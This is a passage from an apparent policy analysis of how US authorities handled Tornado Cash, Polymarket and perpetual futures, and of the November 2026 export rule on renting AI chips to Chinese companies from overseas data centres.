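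American companies reacted within days. GitHub, which hosts software, removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin in the pools. The main website went offline, and two companies that connect apps to Ethereum blocked requests to Tornado Cash.

The pools went on accepting deposits. Someone used them to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, who could not refuse it and so technically received money from a sanctioned source. OFAC had to explain that it would not prioritize such cases.

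Some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions, began excluding Tornado Cash transactions. At the peak in November 2022, about 79% of new blocks came through services that excluded sanctioned addresses, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. With 21% of blocks still open to it, a Tornado Cash transaction would wait an average of 1 ÷ 0.21, or 4.8, blocks, which is just under a minute and a delay most users would hardly notice.

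Even so, deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. The programs still worked as well as before, so the fall must have come mostly from people who feared breaking the law, could no longer find the website, or worried that exchanges would reject their money. Having fewer users also made the mixer less useful to those who stayed.

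Use of Tornado Cash partly recovered. Deposits in the first half of 2024 reached nearly $2 billion, more than in all of 2023, according to the data firm Flipside. Some of this was the money OFAC most wanted to stop. United Nations experts reported that North Korea had laundered $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024.

The Lazarus Group had used other mixers in the meantime. OFAC sanctioned Blender in May 2022, and its apparent successor, Sinbad, took over until the authorities seized its website in November 2023. Elliptic thought the hackers returned to Tornado Cash because of this closure. Action against mixers with operators had left Tornado Cash, which had none, as the most dependable choice.

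### The appeals court ruling

Coinbase funded a lawsuit by six Tornado Cash users against the Treasury. The law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury argued that the pools were property belonging to an organisation made up of the founders and token holders, and a federal judge in Texas agreed in 2023.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in November 2024. It reasoned that the pools were not property because an owner of property can keep others out, and nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. It also ruled that they were not contracts, because there was no second party to agree to anything, and not services, because no person was doing any work. The court acknowledged that criminals used Tornado Cash and said that Congress would have to change the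 law.

The ruling covered only smart contracts that nobody could change. OFAC may still be able to block a program that its developer can update, so the decision gives developers an incentive to abandon the controls they would need to stop criminals.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* notes. A month later the Texas court declared the original sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from imposing them again.

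### The case against Roman Storm

The developers were much easier to reach than the pools. Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering, which he appealed. American authorities charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 and arrested Storm in Washington State, while Semenov, a Russian citizen, remained free.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. Later that month, a senior Justice Department official told a crypto conference that writing code without bad intent was not a crime. Prosecutors nevertheless asked to retry Storm on the two unresolved charges.

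Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on the grounds that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard arguments in April 2026. Prosecutors had wanted a three-week retrial that October, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm. In August, with the acquittal request still undecided, Failla moved the retrial to April 26, 2027 (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)). The existing conviction carries up to five years in prison. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* points out that if she overturns it, prosecutors will have to decide whether to continue a case that their own superiors have scrutinised.

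Prosecutors rely on what the founders did control. The founders paid for a website that made the pools easy to use, and they helped organise relayers, who submitted withdrawals for a fee so that a user's new address did not need any ether of its own. From 2022, relayers had to lock up TORN, a token that the founders owned, to appear on the website. This requirement supported the token's price.

The founders also knew about the thefts. After hackers stole more than $600 million from the network behind an online game in March 2022, the founders added a check for sanctioned addresses to the website. A thief could get around the check by moving the money to a new address before depositing it. Prosecutors say the founders knew the check was useless, which makes it resemble BitMEX's geofence.

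Storm's lawyers reply that he never held anyone's money and could not have stopped any transfer after May 2020. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* describes the dispute over whether he offered lawful software or profited from crime. Knowing that criminals use a product is different from agreeing to help them, and many honest people wanted privacy. The defence also argues that code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

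FinCEN gave the defence some help in its 2019 guidance, which said that a person who supplies anonymising software is not a money transmitter, but one who provides an anonymising service is. It is hard to say which category fits a founder who writes a program, gives up control of it and then runs the most convenient website for using it.

Failla refused to dismiss the charges in 2024. She held that the criminal law on money transmission doesn't require control of the funds, and that prosecuting Storm for what the software did would not punish him for expressing an idea. That leaves the website as the main issue in dispute. At the April hearing, the two sides disagreed about how much the website did, and the head of the DeFi Education Fund complained that the government "still does not understand the tech" (Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*).

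The fund has warned that if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code a stranger misuses. This seems overstated, because Storm also ran a website, owned a token whose value depended on the mixer's use, and continued after learning of specific thefts. The other prominent case is broadly similar. The two founders of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin mixing app, received prison sentences of five and four years in 2025. Like Storm, they never held customers' coins, but they collected fees and ran the server that arranged the mixing.

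None of these defendants had only published code. Developers still have some reason to worry, because prosecutors have not said clearly how much more than that a developer must do to face charges. Protos reported that at the same hearing, one prosecutor seemed to suggest that even users whose money mixed with criminal funds might be liable. The House of Representatives passed a broad crypto bill in July 2025, and members of both parties introduced another in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution. Until Congress enacts a law, the limits of developers' liability depend on cases like Storm's.

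Convicting Storm would not shut down the pools. It might deter another developer from building a mixer with a polished website and a token, or it might persuade the next one to stay anonymous.

### What the authorities could reach

The people and companies around Tornado Cash were reachable in varying degrees.

| Part | Who could obey an order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Main website | Its operators and hosts | It went offline, but others put up copies |
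| Published code | GitHub | It removed the code, then restored it within weeks |
| Connections to Ethereum | Two large American providers | They blocked requests, but users could connect in other ways |
| Stablecoins in the pools | Circle | It froze about $75,000 |
| Block production | Many separate businesses | Most left transactions out for a time, while the rest included them |
| Developers | Storm and Pertsev | Courts convicted both, while Semenov stayed free |
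| Pools | Nobody | They kept working |

Garantex, by contrast, had managers who could have closed it at any time, but they lived where American orders had no force and could replace whatever the authorities seized abroad.

Having no operator also leaves users without help when something goes wrong. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. It said that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that such privacy apps rely on, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026). An attacker could presumably forge the proof needed for a withdrawal and take other people's deposits. A company would suspend withdrawals and repair its software, but nobody can repair Tornado Cash's pools, so this weakness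 could empty them, which sanctions failed to do.

Sanctions, seizures and prosecutions depended on finding someone who could shut the service down and who was within reach of a cooperative government.

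## Polymarket and perpetual futures: from ban to licence

Shayne Coplan ran the prediction market Polymarket from New York, so American authorities could easily find someone able to change it. In January 2022 the CFTC fined his company $1.4 million for running an unlicensed exchange. A Panamanian company then took over the website, which blocked American users. By the end of 2025 Polymarket owned a CFTC-licensed American exchange. In 2026 the agency began to approve perpetual futures, the main product in its case against BitMEX.

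### How a prediction market works

A prediction market lets people trade on whether something will happen. Polymarket usually offers a pair of contracts on each question, "yes" and "no", and the winning contract pays $1. A "yes" price of 75 cents means that "no" costs 25 cents and that traders collectively put the chance at about 75%. Someone who buys 100 "yes" contracts at that price pays $75 and ends up with either $100 or nothing.

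The CFTC treats these contracts as swaps, a type of derivative that the public may trade only on a registered exchange. Polymarket had offered more than 900 markets without registering, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com*. Customers needed only an email address and a username, and paid in the stablecoin USDC. They traded against a pool of tokens that other users supplied in return for a 2% fee on each trade. Polymarket earned money only when it supplied tokens itself, and told the CFTC it had made no profit on $130 million of trading.

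Polymarket's staff also decided the result whenever a question's outcome was unclear. The company could therefore have money in a market and decide who had won, the kind of conflict of interest that a registered exchange must have rules to prevent.

Polymarket ran on smart contracts, as Tornado Cash did, but they gave it much less protection. Only Polymarket's website showed which question a contract referred to, so the CFTC reasoned that even people who traded directly on the blockchain depended on the company.

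### The 2022 order and the move to Panama

The CFTC (2022) announced the order on January 3. Polymarket had until January 14 to stop offering trading that broke American law and wind down its noncompliant markets. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Crypto prediction market platform Polymarket settles with CFTC for $1.4 million* (2022), Polymarket said it would have to close only three markets early. The CFTC had reduced the fine because Polymarket cooperated.

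The order contains no promise to block Americans, although news reports later described the settlement that way. It let Polymarket either get a licence or end the illegal trading in some other way, and it set no standard for geofencing or KYC. These omissions are surprising because the CFTC had settled with BitMEX only five months earlier.

On January 11, three days before the deadline, Polymarket changed its terms of use to name a Panamanian company, Adventure One, as the operator. Blockratize stayed in New York and licensed its software to Adventure One, according to Polymarket's later settlement with the Ontario Securities Commission, *In the Matter of Blockratize Inc. and Adventure One QSS Inc* (2025). The day after the change, Polymarket also began to move its most sensitive decisions out of the New York company by replacing its staff committee with UMA, a decentralised system for settling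 disputes about facts.

Trading volume doesn't seem to have fallen after the order. The Ontario settlement puts total volume at about $254 million between June 2020 and May 2023. If that figure is comparable with the CFTC's $130 million, Polymarket averaged roughly $7 million a month before the order and slightly more in the 17 months after it. The totals don't show whether Americans had never mattered much to the business, foreign customers replaced them, or many Americans stayed.

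### The 2024 election and the closed investigations

Polymarket became famous during the 2024 presidential campaign, when people traded more than $3 billion on who would win. American newspapers and broadcasters quoted its odds, although Americans could not legally trade on the site. A week after the election, federal agents searched the Manhattan home of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, and took his phone.

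In July 2025, the Justice Department and the CFTC closed their investigations into whether Polymarket still let Americans trade, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Axios' *Polymarket to return to U.S. after acquisition*. Neither announced charges. Axios adds that an "unknown number" of Americans had found ways around the block on US users.

That number would be the best measure of whether the 2022 order worked. BitMEX's internal reports became public because prosecutors brought a case and put them in court documents, but the Polymarket investigations were closed, so the equivalent evidence stayed in government files. Many Americans plausibly used a VPN to reach the offshore site, since it did not ask most customers for identity documents, but nobody outside the investigations can say whether the company ignored these users as BitMEX had.

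### Buying a licensed exchange

On July 21, 2025, Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX, a small American derivatives business, for $112 million. The CFTC had licensed QCEX's exchange, QCX, only 12 days earlier. QCEX had little trading, so Polymarket was mostly paying for the licence, which would have taken much longer to get by applying. FIA's *CFTC chair pushes future-proof derivatives oversight* describes years of delay in the agency's licence reviews before they sped up in 2025. Slow reviews make existing licences more valuable, which in this case benefited QCEX's owners.

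The first licence did not let brokers hold accounts for the exchange's customers. The CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation* removed that restriction on November 24 at Polymarket's request, which let Polymarket reach Americans through the brokerage apps they already used. In return, the exchange said it had built surveillance for trades placed through brokers and would write new rules for clearing them, the process that ensures both sides of a trade get paid. It also agreed not to start trading through brokers until the CFTC had tested its data reports.

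Polymarket opened its American exchange to a first group of customers in December 2025. The offshore site continued separately, an arrangement that resembles Binance's split between Binance.com and Binance.US. The licence covers the American exchange, but it doesn't stop an American with a VPN from using the offshore one, where the choice of markets may be wider.

### Disputes with the states

American states license and tax sports betting, and a contract on who will win a football match is hard to tell apart from a bet. The CFTC now lets licensed exchanges list such contracts by self-certifying that the contracts comply with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Likely Road Ahead for the CFTC Under Chair Selig* (2025) contrasts this with the agency's approach under President Biden. In September 2025, CFTC staff warned exchanges that sports contracts could bring lawsuits and enforcement by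 states, according to a timeline in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026).

Polymarket soon had several such disputes. In January 2026 Nevada's gaming regulator sued it, and a state judge temporarily barred it from offering contracts there. That same month, Tennessee's betting regulator ordered it to stop selling sports contracts. In February Polymarket sued Massachusetts to head off a similar case. It argues that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over licensed derivatives exchanges, so a state can't ban what the agency permits. Federal judges had already disagreed about this argument in cases involving Polymarket's main competitor, Kalshi.

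The states have a reasonable complaint, since an exchange that lists sports contracts can avoid the age limits, taxes and gambling-addiction rules that a licensed bookmaker must follow. But a single national market would be hard to run if each state could veto its contracts. Coming onshore also made it easier for states to act against Polymarket. Nevada would have struggled to enforce an order against a company in Panama, but Polymarket's American exchange has a federal licence and a $112 million investment to protect.

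### Ontario kept its ban

In April 2025, less than three months before QCX got its American licence, an Ontario tribunal approved a settlement that excluded Polymarket from the province. Ontario bans the sale to individuals of options that last less than 30 days and pay either a fixed amount or nothing, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC reaches settlement with current and former operators of Polymarket*. About 58% of Polymarket's trading took place within 30 days of a contract's end.

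Polymarket stayed open to Ontario for 16 months after it officially shut out Americans. It blocked purchases from the province on May 26, 2023, after the regulator contacted it, but did not add Ontario to the exclusions in its terms of use until December 2024. Moving to Panama had not prompted it to check where else its product was banned.

The Ontario Securities Commission estimated that Polymarket had earned $22,966.75 from Ontario residents. The two companies paid that amount, a penalty of 200,000 Canadian dollars and 25,000 towards the cost of the investigation. Excluding the investigation costs, they paid about seven times their Ontario revenue, while Binance paid 2.7 times its American revenue. The sums were tiny, but a company that expected this ratio everywhere would expect to profit from breaking the rule only if it thought its chance of punishment was below about 14%.

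The Capital Markets Tribunal's *Ontario Securities Commission v Blockratize Inc* (2025) also barred both companies from trading securities or derivatives for two years. Both companies undertook to keep Ontarians out permanently unless the regulator agrees to a change, and a senior officer must certify twice that the controls remain in place. Coplan signed the undertaking in New York, and an officer of Adventure One signed in Girona, Spain. As with BitMEX, the regulator relies mainly on the company's certificates, and neither agency has published a count of the customers who got past the controls.

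### Opening the door to foreign exchanges

Perpetual futures took longer to legalise than election bets. An ordinary future has to match the price of the asset when it expires. Perpetuals never expire, so exchanges use regular "funding" payments between customers to keep the perpetual's price close to the asset's. If a bitcoin perpetual rises above the price of bitcoin, customers betting on a rise pay those betting on a fall, which encourages selling. At a rate of 0.01% every eight hours, a customer with a $20,000 bet on a rise would pay $6 a day, which is 0.03% of the position but 0.6% of the deposit if the customer put down only $1,000.

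In August 2025 CFTC staff reminded foreign exchanges that existing rules offered access to the United States without a full American licence. An exchange regulated in its home country can register as a "foreign board of trade" and give Americans direct access, as Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Foreign Boards of Trade Registration* (2025) explains. The agency's acting chairman, Caroline Pham, presented the advisory as a way to bring back trading that had been "driven out of the United States" (CFTC (2025)). Staff blamed recent enforcement actions for "confusion and disruption" about which licence a foreign exchange needed, according to Katten's *Setting the Record Straight*.

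The advisory offered less to the old offshore exchanges than this language suggests. A foreign exchange must have rules against abusive trading and a home regulator that has rules comparable to American ones and can share information with the CFTC (FindKnowDo's *CFTC Staff Reaffirms US Rules for Foreign Boards of Trade*). BitMEX would not have met these requirements, because it chose the Seychelles partly to avoid needing a licence.

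Registration also gives a foreign platform little access to ordinary customers. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issue Advisory for Non-U.S. Trading Platforms to Onshore Trading Activity* notes that only firms trading their own money, registered brokers and certain fund managers and advisers may use that access. If a product counts as a swap, small investors can trade it only on a fully licensed American exchange.

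Singapore Exchange, a long-established stock and derivatives exchange, fits the framework much better. In September 2026 the CFTC cleared it to offer bitcoin and ether perpetuals directly to eligible American institutions, according to *CFTC clears Singapore Exchange crypto perpetual futures for US institutional access* (Roy, 2026). Large American trading firms can now trade these products abroad without setting up a company in Jersey, as one of Binance's customers did.

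### Perpetuals for the American public

Michael Selig, who became CFTC chairman in December 2025, called bringing perpetuals onshore a "priority", according to Steptoe's *Why Can't We Be Friends*. On May 29, 2026, the agency approved a bitcoin perpetual on Kalshi's exchange, one day after Kalshi submitted it. Kalshi's chief executive said customers traded $1 billion of perpetuals in the first week (Markets Media's *CFTC's Selig Pledges Responsible Regulation of Perpetual Futures*). That figure is larger than the money customers put up, because volume counts the full value of leveraged positions, but it still shows that Americans wanted the product.

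Terry Duffy, who runs CME, the largest American futures exchange, opposed the change. CME has an obvious interest in keeping out new competitors, but there are better reasons to worry. A customer with 20 times leverage can lose the whole deposit in an ordinary day's trading, even on a licensed exchange.

In November 2026 the CFTC approved Backpack, a blockchain-based exchange. *Backpack secures CFTC approval for blockchain-based US derivatives exchange* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that Backpack plans to offer leveraged crypto perpetuals around the clock and to accept dollars or crypto as collateral. Backpack's companies hold separate registrations as an exchange, a clearing house and a broker.

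These licences add protections that offshore exchanges usually lacked.

| Licence | What it allows | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Designated contract market | An exchange open to the American public | Contracts that are hard to manipulate, limits on large positions, conflict-of-interest rules, and records for the CFTC |
| Derivatives clearing organization | Guaranteeing payment to both sides of a trade | Enough money to survive the default of a large member |
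| Futures commission merchant | Holding customers' money and passing on their orders | KYC, minimum capital, and separation of customers' money from the firm's own |
| Foreign board of trade | Direct access for certain Americans to an exchange abroad | A comparable home regulator that shares information |

Clearing may matter most for a leveraged product. When prices fall quickly, some customers lose more than they deposited, and the exchange has to find money to pay the winners. Offshore exchanges typically keep a reserve for this, and if it runs out, they close some of the winners' positions early. A licensed clearing house must hold resources against such losses, and the CFTC can check those resources.

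The value of these rules also depends on enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the CFTC has fewer staff than it used to, and that Selig would not commit at his nomination hearing to accepting extra money for crypto oversight. If the CFTC approves more leveraged products with fewer staff, it may struggle to supervise them.

### Two routes for Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid is a large perpetuals exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Customers connect a crypto wallet and trade without showing identity documents. Its main website blocks Americans. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, Hyperliquid has identifiable developers who keep changing it, though outside operators also help run the network.

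CFTC chair Selig said Hyperliquid could serve Americans either by registering as an exchange or by working through one that already has a licence (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Says Retail Derivatives Platforms Need Licenses or Partners*, 2026). He ruled out a special exemption for trading on a blockchain (Stephanie, *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid’s US entry*, 2026).

If Hyperliquid registers, a company will have to take responsibility for the market and watch for manipulation, and someone will have to check the customers. Partnering with a licensed exchange is probably easier. The exchange would take on those duties while Hyperliquid supplied technology or trading, and the offshore version could continue much as before. Polymarket has a similar arrangement, except that it owns its licensed exchange.

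President Trump had already said publicly that the CFTC was working to bring Hyperliquid onshore. On the day he spoke, trading in options on Hyperliquid Strategies, a listed company linked to the exchange's token, was nearly eight times its average (The Defiant's *Trump Says CFTC Working to Onshore Hyperliquid*). That morning, before the remark, one buyer paid $65,000 for options that nearly tripled in price by the close. The purchase could have been luck, but it shows how much money can depend on a hint about which company will get a licence.

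### Leveraged trading and the CLARITY Act

The CFTC has broad power over derivatives but little over ordinary "spot" trading, where a customer buys a token. The CLARITY Act would set rules for crypto markets more generally. The House passed it in July 2025, but on September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing it, short of the 60 votes required. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill was still stalled in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

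In August, Selig had already told staff to look for ways to use the agency's existing powers if the bill failed, Orrick reported. This led to an October notice that set out possible rules and asked for comments by December 14. The notice relies on a 2010 law that lets the CFTC regulate retail trades in commodities "offered" with leverage, unless the seller delivers the commodity within 28 days.

The agency's preliminary reading of "offered" is very broad. Suppose an exchange offers to lend customers money to buy bitcoin. A customer turns down the loan, pays the full $1,000, and leaves the bitcoin on the exchange for two months. The CFTC could still regulate the purchase because the exchange offered a loan and never delivered the bitcoin to her. If she had promptly moved it to her own wallet, the rules would probably not apply.

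Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) explains that the CFTC would create a new category of exchange for these trades. Customers would have to trade through registered intermediaries, and only those intermediaries and the banks they sponsor could lend to them. The CFTC would also set standards for disclosure, margin and liquidation (the forced sale of a customer's position). It has not yet written the rules.

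Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* predicts that the industry will welcome the framework and the states will scrutinise it. A court could decide that Congress did not mean to cover a customer who declined a loan. A later CFTC chairman could also try to repeal by rule what an earlier one created by rule, though this would take longer than withdrawing a staff letter. Firms that build a business on the framework therefore take a political risk that an act of Congress would largely have removed.

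### Why the CFTC changed course

One explanation is that enforcement worked slowly, and after years of penalties firms accepted that they needed a licence to serve Americans. If so, punished firms should be the main applicants, and they should have begun to change before the government did. OKX fits fairly well, because it opened an American exchange in April 2025, two months after its guilty plea. Polymarket's purchase of a licence also fits in part. The company paid 80 times its 2022 fine, which would make little sense if it expected to serve Americans freely from Panama.

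But Polymarket announced the purchase only after both federal investigations had ended. The perpetuals record fits this explanation even less well, because Kalshi and Singapore Exchange got early approvals without having gone through prosecutions like those of BitMEX and Binance. BitMEX said in 2025 that it still barred Americans, and Binance's main exchange is still officially closed to them. The explanation would be much stronger if internal documents showed that Polymarket was preparing to apply for a licence in 2022 or 2023.

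The timing fits a political explanation better. In February 2025, two weeks after Pham became acting chairman, the CFTC said it would stop "regulation by enforcement", according to a timeline in a letter from the industry group FIA (2025). The closed investigations, faster licence reviews, new treatment of sports contracts and approval of perpetuals all followed within 16 months, though the main law on derivatives did not change. The pardons of BitMEX's and Binance's founders came in the same period.

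The president's son, Donald Trump Jr., became an adviser to the prediction market Kalshi in January 2025 and joined Polymarket's advisory board that August, when his investment firm bought a stake in Polymarket. The investigations had closed by then, so the investment alone cannot explain why they ended. But it makes later decisions in Polymarket's favour harder for outsiders to trust.

Politics doesn't explain everything, though. In September 2024, under President Biden, a federal judge ruled that the CFTC had been wrong to stop Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, so Kalshi was offering election contracts before Trump won. If agency records showed that staff were already close to approving perpetuals in 2024, the political explanation would be weaker still. If a future administration hostile to crypto kept the licences, that would also suggest that they depended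 on more than politics.

The last explanation is that regulators gave in to a market they couldn't stop. Perpetuals had grown for a decade without a proper American version, and Polymarket became widely known while officially closed to Americans. States likewise licensed online poker after years of offshore play. Selig and Pham both talked about bringing trading back to the US, and so at least conceded that the bans had moved much of it abroad.

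Ontario is a counterexample, because its regulator faced the same website and kept its ban. But demand there was much lower, with 28,454 recorded visitors in three years. Testing this explanation properly would require figures on how many Americans used offshore exchanges before and after they were blocked. If American use fell by 90% and stayed low, regulators had a choice, but if it hardly fell, the ban was mostly excluding law-abiding customers. The Justice Department and the CFTC may have such figures for Polymarket but have not released them.

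On the available evidence, political change best explains why the reversal came in 2025. The size of the offshore market helps explain why officials cared about these particular products. Enforcement probably explains why Polymarket returned by buying a licensed exchange instead of just unblocking American customers.

### What the next firm will learn

In October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket, valuing it at about $8 billion before the investment. The 2022 fine was less than one five-thousandth of that valuation, and the fine and the purchase of QCEX together came to only 1.4% of it.

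This comparison is a little unfair to the CFTC. The agency was punishing a small company that had handled $130 million in trades and reported no profit from them, and it could not have fined Polymarket for later success. Much of the $8 billion also reflects what investors hoped to earn from the legal American market. But a founder deciding whether to launch without a licence will consider the possible prize as well as early profits. A 1% chance of building an $8 billion company, for example, is worth $80 million on average, or 57 times the fine.

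Kalshi is the better comparison for that founder. It got its licence in 2020, before it opened to the public, and spent years arguing with the CFTC over what it could list. Polymarket got most of the attention during the 2024 election, while Kalshi was still in court. Obeying the law delayed Kalshi but did not make it lose the market. Investors valued it at $11 billion in December 2025, more than they had valued Polymarket two months earlier.

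A founder might reasonably copy either Polymarket or Kalshi. Polymarket's route depends on a cheap settlement and a friendlier government arriving in time, and Zhao went to prison before he was pardoned. A founder who copies Kalshi needs the regulator, or a court, to approve the product before an offshore competitor takes all the customers. Regulators can't do much about founders' optimism that the first route will work, but they can make Kalshi's route more attractive by deciding applications faster.

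Licensing depended on firms valuing American customers more than the freedom they gave up to serve them, and on the regulator being willing to approve a product those customers wanted.

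## Computing power: the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

American controls on AI chips restrict what companies may send abroad, unlike the rules in most of the crypto cases. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed broad limits on sending advanced chips to China in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to data centres that rent them to Chinese companies in this way on a large scale. American officials can't easily inspect or fine a Malaysian data centre, so the rule relies on the data centre's need for more American chips.

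### Why renting was allowed

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100 AI chips could therefore rent thousands of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't get the chips shipped to them.

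On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law by November, so the administration used its existing power over goods. The new rule makes renting chips to Chinese companies a reason to require a licence for the chips, but it doesn't ban the rentals.

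The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

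### What needs a licence

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new licence requirements.

One licence requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Computing is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in American export rules.

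Several details make this requirement harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres.** If an operator networks several sites to share work as a single system, their computing counts together.
- **Later changes.** An owner who bought chips for local customers and then wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if someone else imported them.
- **No minimum American content.** American export law normally ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product. Here, a covered American chip stays under American rules even inside a server that a Malaysian company built.
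- **Knowledge.** In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from deliberate ignorance. A supplier can't escape by declining to ask, as BitMEX tried to do with its customers.

Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This threat fills a gap in the government's legal power, because nobody is exporting anything if the chips are already in Malaysia and the customer hasn't changed. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

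The other requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips sent to these five countries more likely than normal to be diverted to China and other restricted places. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files regular reports, so an American cloud company can expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one.

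The rule also exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption may be hard to police, because many of the same chips can train a language model. The data centre would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, without a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed for some calculations:

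1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated processing speed. That is consistent with a January rule on sales to China, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes the H200 as a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
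| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 server | 40,000 | 301 |

Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The chip supplier needs a licence because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese and 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold. If the subsidiary rents only 500 and the data centre has no other such customers, the supplier doesn't need one.

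The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, released in December 2024. The run took about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It would have taken five months on 758 chips. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which would take more than four and a half years on 758 chips. The threshold therefore leaves room for experiments and for models that need fairly little computing power, but is a serious obstacle to training very large ones.

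The rule is less of an obstacle to running a finished model for customers than to training one. A company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres and send each user's request to whichever centre was free. Training a model across those sites would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites to do so would probably make them "linked".

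### The foreign direct product rule

Most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, and many go to data centres elsewhere in Asia without passing through the United States. American export law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign-made items produced directly from specified American technology or software. The rule can also cover items from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Advanced chips usually meet one of these tests because their designers use American software and the factories use American machines.

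The rule can apply even when both the seller and the buyer are foreign. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that others need a licence to supply with American goods or technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that factories making chips for these companies would need BIS's permission to deliver them. A Taiwanese factory could therefore need an American licence to send a Chinese customer chips that the customer designed itself.

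In November 2026 BIS formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but that was never enforced. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster notes. Without that reach, the remote access rule would have a weak legal basis for covering chips that never entered the United States.

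China's foreign ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The description is fair, because the rule can apply to a chip made in Taiwan, located in Malaysia and used by a Chinese customer. But the legal objection may matter less than practical dependence on the United States, as with dollar payments that clear through New York. A chip factory that defied the United States could lose the American machines and maintenance it needs.

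### Why a data centre might comply

Nvidia meets the conditions for a chokepoint much better than the banks that served Bitfinex did, because buyers can't easily replace its best chips and it is based in California. But a foreign data centre may not have more to lose by keeping its Chinese customers than by dropping them.

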